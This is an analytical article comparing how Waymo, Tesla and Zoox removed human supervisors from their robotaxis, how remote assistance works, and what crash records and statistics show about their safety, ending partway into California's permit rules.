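Tesla's driverless mileage grew after early August, when Electrek dismissed the service as basically a demonstration at low speeds and in small areas. The growth soon made that description outdated.

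Dolgov's claim about a ceiling is harder to test. If cameras failed dangerously in conditions that a car meets once every five million miles, Tesla's cars would have met them about twice in the 10 million autonomous miles they had driven by December. Waymo's fleet, at four million miles a week, would meet them about every nine days. A weakness that rarely appears in a small service could therefore stop it from growing. Texas and Florida have plenty of glare and heavy rain to test the cameras, but very little snow.

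Some of Waymo's best-known failures in 2026 were errors of judgment. Its cars drove into flooded streets and freeway construction zones despite having cameras, lidar and radar. Lidar can measure the distance to a traffic cone precisely, but the software still has to interpret a row of cones as a closed lane.

Missing sensors do not clearly explain all of Tesla's failures either. In Dallas, a driverless Model Y turned into a car park at 5 miles per hour and hit a thin metal chain across the entrance, as another Tesla had done in Austin the previous September, according to ArenaEV. Lidar might have helped at such short range, but a thin chain is hard for any sensor to detect. In October NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, according to the agency's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The petitioner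 supplied three video links, and the agency had not yet decided whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, lidar would not have solved the problem, because a car needs a camera or a map to know the speed limit.

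## How each company removed the human supervisor

Every robotaxi company, whatever sensors it uses, must decide when its cars can run without a person inside ready to intervene. In February 2026 Tesla let only a few of its Austin cars carry passengers without a monitor. This limit held back its driverless service there more than a shortage of cars did.

A supervisor makes it hard to tell how good the software is. Suppose that once every 20,000 miles the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash, and the supervisor corrects 99 out of 100 of these mistakes. The cars will crash only once every two million miles. Without the supervisor, cars running the same software will crash 100 times as often.

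Supervisors are also expensive. If one costs $25 an hour and the car gives two rides an hour, wages add $12.50 to the cost of each ride. A safety driver who fails to brake shares the blame for a crash, but without one, the company alone is responsible for the car's driving.

### What a company has to show first

No federal standard exists for driving software, so each company decides what evidence it needs to remove the human supervisor. Waymo published its method in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) and has expanded on it since.

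Waymo's goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which means that the remaining danger is acceptably low, not zero. To argue that it has met this goal, Waymo writes a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, explained the approach. Two years later Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, listed the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a new release of its system. Six concern how the car drives:

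| What Waymo examines | What it compares the results with |
|---|---|
| Avoiding crashes that other road users start | A benchmark, such as a model of a sober driver who is watching the road |
| Predicted crashes per million miles, by severity | Human drivers, adjusted to make the comparison fair |
| Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Target rates |
| Obeying traffic laws | Minimum scores and target rates |
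| Driving near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Targets that depend on the setting |
| Situations likely to cause serious injury | Requirements for coverage and driving skill |

The other six cover hazards in the whole system, cybersecurity, engineering requirements, software bugs, unresolved risks and monitoring after launch.

To predict how often its cars would crash without a safety driver, Waymo has to work out what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened. If a safety driver brakes for a pedestrian, engineers can replay the event in simulation and let the software keep driving. Suppose the cars crash once in a million supervised miles, and simulation shows that safety drivers prevented three more crashes. The prediction for driverless operation is then four crashes per million miles. Its accuracy depends on how well the simulator models what the pedestrian would have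 done.

Staff responsible for each criterion report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board can approve a release with limits on weather, total mileage or mileage per city, and Waymo then introduces the release gradually. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has sometimes blocked a whole deployment.

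The method's main weakness is that outsiders cannot see the threshold for passing. Favarò and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, published no numerical targets and argued that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Waymo therefore sets its own standard and decides whether it has met it. Separate teams write the safety case and run the tests, which should reduce bias, but both teams work for Waymo, which wants to launch.

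Still, the method requires Waymo to make a prediction before the launch that crash data can later disprove. It also requires much more than a large number of miles. Waymo had driven five million miles on public roads before it removed its test drivers near Phoenix, according to its application to California for driverless testing, but nobody could judge the software from that total without knowing how often those drivers had prevented a crash.

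### Tesla's first cars without monitors

Tesla opened its Austin service on 22 June 2025 with an employee monitoring the car from the front passenger seat and chase cars following, InsideEVs reported. A person in that seat cannot take the wheel as easily as a safety driver can, so Tesla was relying on its software more than it did in the Bay Area. Tesla later told the Senate that it had run a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025, although every car had an employee in it for the first seven months.

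In December Musk announced that Tesla was testing cars with nobody inside. Paying customers began riding without a monitor on 22 January 2026. Musk congratulated Tesla's AI team in a post reproduced in Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026), but he gave no mileage, error rate or other standard that the cars had met.

A rider's video soon showed that employees were following in other cars. In *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’*, Hurd (2026) accepted that Musk's claim was literally true, since no monitor was inside the taxi. But following a taxi requires a second car as well as at least one employee, so Tesla was probably spending more to supervise those rides than before.

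Hurd thought a recent software change had made Tesla more confident. FSD used to alert the driver to take over immediately when it met certain errors, but the new version kept trying to recover on its own. A driverless car needs this ability because it has no driver to take over, but fewer alerts do not prove that the software makes fewer mistakes. Hurd expected Tesla to keep the chase cars for as long as FSD sometimes needed a human.

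Tesla had stopped using chase cars by 28 January, as Musk told investors that day. The chase-car stage with customers had lasted about six days, and an ice storm interrupted service on two of them. If Tesla's one driverless car covered 190 miles a day, the average for a Waymo, it drove fewer than 800 miles in that time. Tesla also had results from its empty test cars and seven months of monitored rides, but it did not publish enough about either for outsiders to judge its decision.

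Riders had trouble finding Tesla's driverless car. David Moss, a Tesla enthusiast, travelled to Austin to look for it and took 42 rides, all with an employee in the car. On the last five, the employee sat in the driver's seat. Electrek concluded in *Tesla’s ‘unsupervised’ Robotaxis vanish a week after pre-earnings announcement* (2026) that the January launch was a marketing stunt that Tesla would never repeat.

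Moss could have missed a driverless car 42 times in a row even if Tesla was still running one. If one of Tesla's 72 or so Austin cars was driverless and each was equally likely to pick him up, the chance of this was 56 percent. If only ten cars were working, including the driverless one, it was about 1 percent. Electrek reported that only a handful had been operating before the storm, so Tesla may well have paused the driverless rides or limited them to certain places and times. But it did not abandon them, since Robotaxi Tracker's count rose from one driverless car to eight within a month.

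Starting with so few cars was a sensible way to limit the danger, and Waymo's method also caps mileage for this purpose. But a small trial provides little evidence about safety. Even software that crashed once every 50,000 miles, roughly ten times the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers, would have had about a 98 percent chance of driving 800 miles without a crash.

Tesla then removed monitors from more cars, and by late May about 30 in Austin were running without them. By then it had also opened in Dallas and Houston without monitors. In July Tesla had still not driven higher-speed routes without an employee in the car, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). On 12 November Tesla moved to 24-hour service in all eight of its driverless metropolitan areas.

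### Zoox's change of vehicle

Zoox's passenger vehicle has no driver's seat, so the company could not remove its supervisors in stages. Zoox tests its software in converted Toyota Highlander SUVs with a safety driver at the wheel, and carries the public in its own vehicle.

Testing in a Highlander lets Zoox find mistakes in a car that a person can take over. However, its robotaxi has a different shape and weight and can drive in both directions, so the Highlander tests cannot show exactly how it will brake, turn or fit through a gap. Zoox had to be confident in the software before it put the robotaxi on public roads, whereas Tesla could put a monitor back in a Model Y whenever it had doubts.

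### Help from a distance

On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote assistance staff. The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that some of the company's staff worked in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The table combines the companies' written replies with figures that Markey's office obtained afterwards.

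| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help without driving | Answer questions, suggest a path | Give advice, change the route, reboot systems, nudge the car a short distance | Assess the scene, suggest a path |
| Remote driving | None, apart from a 2 mph recovery tool used only in training | Up to 10 mph as a last resort | None |
| Staff on duty | About 70 | No figure | No figure |
| Location | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto | United States |
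| One-way delay in the connection | Typically 150 milliseconds from the US and 250 from abroad | No figure | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Waymo told Markey that its agents do not watch the cars continuously. A car's software sends a request when it encounters something ambiguous, and the first available agent with the right training responds, usually within seconds. The software keeps driving and resolves the "vast majority" of its requests itself before an agent responds. More senior staff, all in the United States, deal with collisions and speak to the police.

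Waymo's recovery tool is for a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to move slowly forward onto the shoulder with the steering at fixed angles. This comes close to remote driving, though Waymo does not call it that.

Waymo said the number of requests for help per mile had fallen over time but did not give the rate. Its staffing limits how much help the cars can receive. With 70 agents on duty at all times, Waymo has 11,760 hours of their work a week. Across 400,000 weekly rides, that is less than two minutes per ride, even if the agents never pause between requests.

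Markey's office argued that overseas staff were risky because they did not need a US driver's licence and their connections were slower. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels nearly three metres in 250 milliseconds. A delay that long matters a great deal to someone steering remotely, but less to someone advising software that can recheck the road before the car moves. The office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody had established a similar limit for remote assistance.

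Bad advice from remote agents is a more convincing worry. Waymo and Zoox both said that their vehicles would reject unsafe guidance. But Markey's office reported that federal investigators found a Waymo had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. Vehicles often request help because they cannot interpret a situation, so they are less able to reject a wrong answer about it than a path that would hit a cyclist they have detected. A US driver's licence might help an agent recognize the rules for school buses, but Markey's office did not know whether this agent had one.

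### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's staff can do more than Waymo's, and some of their attempts have ended badly. Electrek found three crashes in federal reports that happened while an employee was driving remotely:

- In July 2025, in Austin, a monitor asked for help because the car would not move forward. The remote driver took it over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour.
- In January 2026, also in Austin, a remote driver hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 miles per hour after a monitor asked for help with navigation.
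- In May 2026, in Houston, a remote driver was trying to get a car out of a dead-end street when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles per hour.

The monitor was behind the wheel in both Austin crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The monitor could probably have driven the car more safely than a remote operator relying on video. Tesla may have wanted to practise remote recovery before removing the monitors, but this was a poor time to do it if the monitor could have taken over.

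Companies do not file crash reports about remote interventions that go well, so every intervention in the reports ended in a collision, as Electrek noted. Tesla has not disclosed its total number of remote interventions, and three crashes would be much more alarming in 30 attempts than in 30,000.

Tesla told Markey that remote driving is rare and must begin with the car stationary. Remote driving avoids the wait for someone to come and move the car, which is an advantage when the car is blocking a fire engine. Waymo's stricter rule means that more of its stuck cars need a person to go to them.

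### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped in the streets, some at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes requested human confirmation that it was safe to go, a precaution from Waymo's early days, according to IoT Insider. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but that a surge of requests delayed answers and added to the congestion.

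Such a delay can grow quickly. In a hypothetical example, 70 agents who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 140 a minute, which is more than enough for a normal load of 100. If a power cut doubles the load to 200, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an agent. Sharing staff saves money because cars usually need help at different times, but any shared pool falls behind when they all need help at once.

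Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, pointed out that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others. Clearing the street could require moving them in a particular order, which is difficult if staff deal with each car separately.

Emergency services could not get through to Waymo either. City dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

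Waymo later told Markey that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. The cars stranded at junctions in December cast doubt on that claim, though some may have been waiting for an answer over a working connection. The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars could have lost contact while others waited for an answer.

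Waymo's safety method should have identified this problem. Seven months earlier, Favarò and colleagues had listed stranded cars and delays to other traffic among the things Waymo checks for before a release. Either Waymo had not tested a power cut on this scale, or it had underestimated how many requests such a cut would cause.

Waymo began updating its software to give its cars more information about regional power cuts and let them handle dark traffic signals with less help. This is a better solution than hiring enough agents for the worst night of the year. Zoox told Markey that it takes robotaxis out of service when its remote staff become too busy, which is also sensible if it does so before the vehicles get stuck.

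At a San Francisco city hearing on 2 March, Waymo apologized and agreed with officials that first responders too often had to move disabled robotaxis, according to SFCTA, the city's transport planning agency. Members of the city's Board of Supervisors still doubted that Waymo was ready for another emergency, KQED reported in *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

### Whether the supervisor only moved elsewhere

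On Tesla's first "driverless" customer rides in January 2026, a supervisor followed in the car behind. These rides fit a criticism sometimes made of robotaxis, that the supervisor has only been moved somewhere else.

Waymo has too few remote agents for them to watch every car closely enough to prevent a crash. If its cars average 20 miles per hour, they need about 200,000 hours to drive their four million miles a week. That means an average of nearly 1,200 cars are moving at any time, or 17 for each agent. At $25 an hour, all the agents together would cost about 74 cents per ride, compared with $12.50 for a safety driver in every car.

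Speed is an even stronger argument against the claim, because a car at 25 miles per hour travels 11 metres every second and Waymo's agents take seconds to answer. If a child runs into the road, the software has to brake by itself. Zoox also said its vehicles do not depend on remote staff to avoid collisions.

Tesla is harder to judge. It told Markey that remote staff connect to a car only when Tesla's internal software assigns them to one, but when it had eight driverless cars, it could easily have had someone watching each one. Constant watching became less plausible as the fleet grew. To watch 500 cars day and night, Tesla would need about 2,100 full-time employees, which would wipe out most of the savings from removing the monitors.

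The critics are right that people still do part of the supervisor's job. Remote agents, roadside crews and sometimes firefighters now get the cars past confusing roadworks, out of dead ends and out of the way of ambulances. During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo's shared staff could not keep up, whereas a safety driver in each car could have driven it through the junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo does not publish how often its cars need help, so outsiders cannot tell whether a fleet twice as large would cope better with the next power cut or cause twice as many blockages.

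## What the crash records show

A driverless car's crash record is a fairly direct test of its software, because nobody inside can correct its mistakes. Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on similar streets. Tesla's early record, when its cars carried safety monitors, was poor. Its driverless cars had a better record by October 2026, but that record was still short.

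### Why raw counts mislead

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo describes the reporting threshold as any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death. The number of miles a company drives per federal crash report is a poor measure of safety.

Electrek made this calculation for Waymo in 2025 and found 1,267 crashes in 125 million driverless miles, or one every 98,600 miles. American drivers have about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so Waymo's cars would seem to crash five times as often as people do. Several differences create that impression:

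- Federal crash reports include very minor contacts. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, leaving out those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour.
- Human drivers often don't tell the police. NHTSA estimates that 60 percent of crashes that only damage property go unreported, and 32 percent of those that injure someone.
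- Companies must report crashes whoever causes them, even when another driver runs into a stationary robotaxi.
- Some streets are much more dangerous than others. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

The human figure of one crash every 500,000 miles is also flawed because it counts crashes rather than the vehicles in them. When two cars collide, police record one crash, but both drivers have had one. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is one crash every 540,000 miles, but the average vehicle was in a crash every 304,000 miles. A robotaxi company reports every crash its cars are in, so 304,000 miles is the fair comparison.

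### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo avoids most of these problems by comparing only crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag, which human records cover more reliably. It builds the human benchmark in three steps:

1. It takes police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32 percent that nobody reports. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbags.
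3. It weights each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. If Waymo does half its driving downtown, downtown's human crash rate makes up half the benchmark.

The table covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. The crash totals are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Crashes involving Waymo | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction |
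|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | About 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% |

Without the adjustment for unreported injuries, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower.

The weighting by place has a larger effect on the results for individual cities, where a comparison with the national average would hide differences in how often people crash. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but it is 90 percent below the human rate in San Francisco and 71 percent below it in Phoenix, because human drivers crash much more often in San Francisco.

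### Why the reduction is 90 percent in one report and 82 in another

Fortune (February 2026) cited Waymo's claim of a 90 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles. The data ran to September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Fortune (November 2026) reported that Waymo had 82 percent fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million miles.

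The 90 percent figure covers only crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while the 82 percent figure covers every crash with an injury, however slight. At about 170 million miles, Waymo reported reductions of 92 percent for serious injuries and 82 percent for all injuries. By 271 million miles, the serious-injury reduction had risen to 95 percent and the reduction for all injuries was still 82 percent, so Waymo's record had not got worse.

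The serious-injury figure is more impressive but less precise, because it is based on only three crashes. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, though even 85 percent would be a very good result.

The types of crash help to explain why Waymo's reduction is larger for serious injuries. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected of human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. A car that obeys traffic lights and watches every direction can avoid most collisions at junctions, which are often severe, but it has much less control over whether another driver hits it from behind.

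Waymo also estimated that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. This assumes that people would otherwise have driven the same miles themselves. Some passengers would have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home, so the cars probably prevented fewer crashes than Waymo estimated.

### Peer review, outside studies and critics

Waymo's researchers have published their method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, with results at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. Reviewers can catch errors in the method, but the researchers still work for Waymo. Waymo also publishes a list that links each crash to its federal report, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

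In a study covering 25 million miles, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 88 percent fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so Waymo's newer cars explain very little of its advantage.

An independent study found a smaller but still large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than human drivers' 4.06. The study was apparently by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group.

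Based on the data available in February, David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than "an equivalent one driven by a human", Fortune reported. Waymo's benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, while a passenger's usual alternative is an Uber driver who is probably sober. Waymo accepts that taxi drivers would make a useful comparison but says no suitable public data exist. Still, to match Waymo, professional drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average driver's, which is hard to believe.

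Some of Waymo's cars are empty between trips, which probably lowers its injury figures a little because nobody is inside to be hurt. But airbags go off whether or not a Waymo has passengers, and crashes that set them off fell by the same 82 percent.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the data are limited because Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped and because catastrophic crashes are rare. The restriction to mapped urban roads matters for expansion, since the data include almost no driving in snow and the comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo suspended service during 2026. The Verge's *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* reported in March that some safety advocates also questioned how the company presents its technology to the public. Waymo's figures support its claim to be safer than the average driver on the streets it serves, but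 they cannot show how it would drive elsewhere.

### Tesla with monitors aboard

In January 2026 Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* counted nine crashes that Tesla had reported in Austin between July and November 2025. A chart in Tesla's results showed that its robotaxis had driven about 500,000 miles by then:

500,000 miles ÷ 9 crashes ≈ 55,000 miles per crash

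Electrek compared Tesla's crash rate with a human rate of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles and found Tesla's nine times as high. Including unreported crashes, it put the human rate at about one crash every 200,000 miles. Fortune (2026) used Tesla's own figure for human drivers, one minor collision every 229,000 miles.

None of these figures for human drivers is clearly based on the number of vehicles in crashes rather than the number of crashes. Counting each vehicle shortens the average distance between police-reported crashes to 304,000 miles. If seven in ten police-reported crashes damage only property, NHTSA's estimates imply about 2.2 crashes in total for every one that police record. Including the unreported crashes would then shorten the distance to about 140,000 miles.

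| What the human figure counts | Miles per crash | Tesla's rate compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 9 times as high |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes | 304,000 | 5.5 times |
| Minor collisions, by Tesla's figure | 229,000 | 4 times |
| All crashes, by Electrek's estimate | 200,000 | 3.6 times |
| Vehicles in all crashes, roughly | 140,000 | 2.5 times |

Tesla's cars looked worse than human drivers on every measure, but the size of the gap depends mostly on how one counts human crashes. Tesla's nine crashes are also a small sample, so its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one crash every 29,000 miles to one every 121,000. That range includes Waymo's raw figure of one every 98,600 miles, so these reports do not prove that Tesla's cars had more crashes per mile than Waymo's.

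However, every Tesla in the calculation had a monitor aboard to prevent crashes, while Waymo's cars had none. The monitors probably prevented some crashes, though Tesla has not published how many, so its software was probably worse than the figure of 55,000 miles suggests. On the other hand, one of the nine crashes seems to be the July 2025 collision with a metal fence, which happened while an employee, rather than the software, was steering the car remotely.

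Electrek saw signs of improvement because Tesla had reported only one crash in October and one in November. Five more followed in December and January. By mid-February Tesla had reported 14 in total, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune divided an estimated 800,000 miles by those 14 crashes and got one crash every 57,000 miles, almost the same rate as before.

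Tesla's record was harder to judge because the company withheld the description of every crash as confidential business information, while Waymo and Zoox published full descriptions. For example, the crash records showed that one of Tesla's cars had collided with a cyclist, but not who was at fault. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had filed some crash reports months late.

### Tesla without monitors

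Tesla's driverless cars had 24 reported crashes by the end of September 2026, and its cars with monitors had 19, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by the Tesla critic Brad Munchen. The driverless crashes began in May, with three a month through July, followed by nine in August and six in September.

Motorhead took this rise as evidence that Tesla's robotaxis were becoming less safe, but their mileage had grown even faster. By late July, they had driven about 380,000 driverless miles and crashed roughly once every 42,000 miles. They drove about 1.6 million more by the end of September, with 15 crashes, or one every 107,000 miles. The raw counts are small and have all the faults described above, but the crash rate fell by more than half, which suggests that the cars were getting safer.

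They also make it easier to judge Tesla's July claim of "zero notable incidents", which Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. Tesla's driverless cars had already had several crashes by then, so the claim was true only if none of those crashes was notable. Some of them could fairly be described that way. According to EVwire, in both crashes that Tesla reported for June, the Tesla was stationary and another driver caused the collision.

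Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report on 22 October. It covers 22 January to 18 October and counts miles driven without a monitor, including 608,130 in Dallas, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). The total was about 3.1 million miles. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026) gives Tesla's main results:

| Outcome | Tesla | Expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|
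| Crashes with an injury | 0 | 9 |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | 0 | 4 |
| Collisions with pedestrians or cyclists | 0 | No figure |

Tesla based the figures for human drivers on police data. They are about 2.9 injury crashes and 1.3 airbag crashes per million miles, both lower than Waymo's benchmarks for Austin, where Tesla did most of its driverless driving. So Tesla does not seem to have exaggerated how often people crash.

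The claim of no injuries is more doubtful. Motorhead found that a driverless crash in August or September, within the period of Tesla's report, sent someone to hospital. Both accounts can be right only if Tesla defines an injury crash more narrowly than the federal reports do, perhaps by leaving out crashes that police did not record or that its car did not cause. DoNews' summary also needs some caution, because an AI model wrote it and it lists cities in Texas, Florida and California, although Tesla had no driverless service in California.

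Even so, one injury crash would be far fewer than nine. If human drivers would have had nine, a company whose cars were no safer would have had three or fewer only about 2 percent of the time. Tesla's result is therefore decent evidence that its cars injured people less often than human drivers do, unless the report left out several injury crashes.

Lambert notes that Tesla updates its report weekly, while Waymo publishes its data about three months after each quarter ends. Tesla's figures are useful for tracking a fleet that changes quickly, but its newest vehicle, the Cybercab, still had little history. It was in eight crashes in about its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). It is impossible to tell whether that is a lot without the Cybercab's mileage.

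### How many miles are enough

A company can drive a long way without a certain type of crash simply because that type is rare. If such crashes happen at a steady average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is:

e^(−*rn*)

This falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. So if a company has had no such crashes in *n* miles, it can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. To show at that confidence that it is no worse than human drivers, it needs to drive about 3/*h* miles without such a crash, where *h* is the human rate per mile.

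American roads have about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving, so for deaths the distance is:

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

More common outcomes need much less driving. The other human rates below are Waymo's benchmarks for all its cities together.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
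| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Tesla had driven about 3.3 million driverless miles by 21 October. That distance provided some evidence about injuries and airbag deployments, but almost none about deaths. With no deaths in that distance, Tesla could rule out only a death rate above 91 per 100 million miles, more than 80 times the human rate. Ruling out a rate above the human one would take 275 million miles without a death. At 558,000 miles a week, its best pace up to then, Tesla would need more than nine years to drive that far. It will probably get there much sooner because its fleet is growing.

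Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June, 82 times Tesla's October total. That was just short of the 275 million mile target, which Waymo would have passed in early July at 3.9 million miles a week. But the target applies only to a record with no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did not cause that crash, but Waymo's other figures include crashes regardless of fault. Counting that death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

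Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about fatal crashes. It has simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of a human driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging, but Waymo ran the simulations itself, and they could not reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

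### Zoox's reports and recalls

Zoox had driven between one and two million driverless miles by spring 2026. By Waymo's overall benchmark, human drivers would have had about four to eight injury crashes over that distance, but probably no serious ones. Even if Zoox had caused no serious injuries, that would have been little evidence that it was safer than human drivers.

The batch of federal reports that contained Tesla's two June crashes also included two five-day reports from Zoox, according to EVwire. NHTSA requires these faster reports after more serious crashes, such as those that injure a pedestrian or set off an airbag. Two reports in a month are too few to calculate a useful rate.

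Zoox's recalls give a better idea of its problems. It issued at least four for its driving software in 2025:

- In March it recalled software that could brake hard without warning. Motorcyclists had run into the back of two of its test cars.
- In early May it changed how its vehicles predict other cars' movements, after an empty robotaxi hit a car in Las Vegas.
- Later in May it acted after a collision with an electric scooter rider in San Francisco. The robotaxi had started to move again while the rider was on the ground beside it.
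- In December it recalled software that could take a vehicle over the centre line near junctions.

Recalls like these are usually software updates, so they cost far less than replacing a part. A company that issues many of them may be careless or quick to admit faults. Zoox's four recalls concerned ordinary driving tasks, such as braking and staying in lane, which suggests that its software still had basic problems shortly before and after the company opened its service to the public.

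### Waymo's failures

Waymo's averages leave out some dangerous driving. If a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, it endangers children but does not add to the injury statistics.

NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Austin's school district recorded about 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars that autumn. Waymo recalled its software in December to fix the problem, but the district reported more violations afterwards, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026. Waymo's violations were troubling, even though human drivers also pass school buses illegally, because the same fault was present across its fleet and remained after the first attempts to fix it.

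On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run into the street from behind an SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo, as Electrek reported, the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before the impact. Slowing that much removes almost nine-tenths of a car's kinetic energy, and the child was not badly hurt. Waymo estimated from its model that a human driver would have hit the child at about twice the speed.

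Waymo's braking may well have been better than a person's, but NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough beforehand. The crash happened as children were arriving at school, when a careful driver might have driven more slowly past a row of parked cars. Waymo's model compares how quickly the car and a human would have reacted from the same speed, so it does not measure whether the car was already going too fast.

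Waymo's cars also drove into flooded streets in 2026. The company issued a recall in June over freeway construction zones, and at the end of November CarScoops reported that Waymo had issued two more safety recalls on the same day, one of which did not yet have a fix.

These failures are compatible with Waymo's low injury rate. Its software is much better than people at avoiding common collisions, but it can misread unusual situations that most drivers would understand. Such mistakes have so far injured few people, partly because the situations are rare. A larger fleet will encounter them more often, so the number of dangerous incidents will rise unless Waymo fixes faults faster than its mileage grows.

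## Permits, freeways and airports

Lars Moravy of Tesla said the company's driverless fleet was small partly because rules differ by city and state. That explanation is most convincing for California, where a company needs permission from two state agencies, and least convincing for Texas, which required no permit in February 2026.

### California's two agencies

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use the state's roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the car may carry passengers and whether the company may charge them. The CPUC requires a DMV permit before it will issue one of its own, according to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency. A company normally goes through three stages:

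| Stage | DMV permit | CPUC permit | Rides the company may give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Testing with a safety driver | Pilot with a driver | Free, with a safety driver |
| 2 | Testing without a driver | Driverless pilot | Free, with no employee in the car |
| 3 | Deployment | Driverless deployment | Paid, with no employee in the car |

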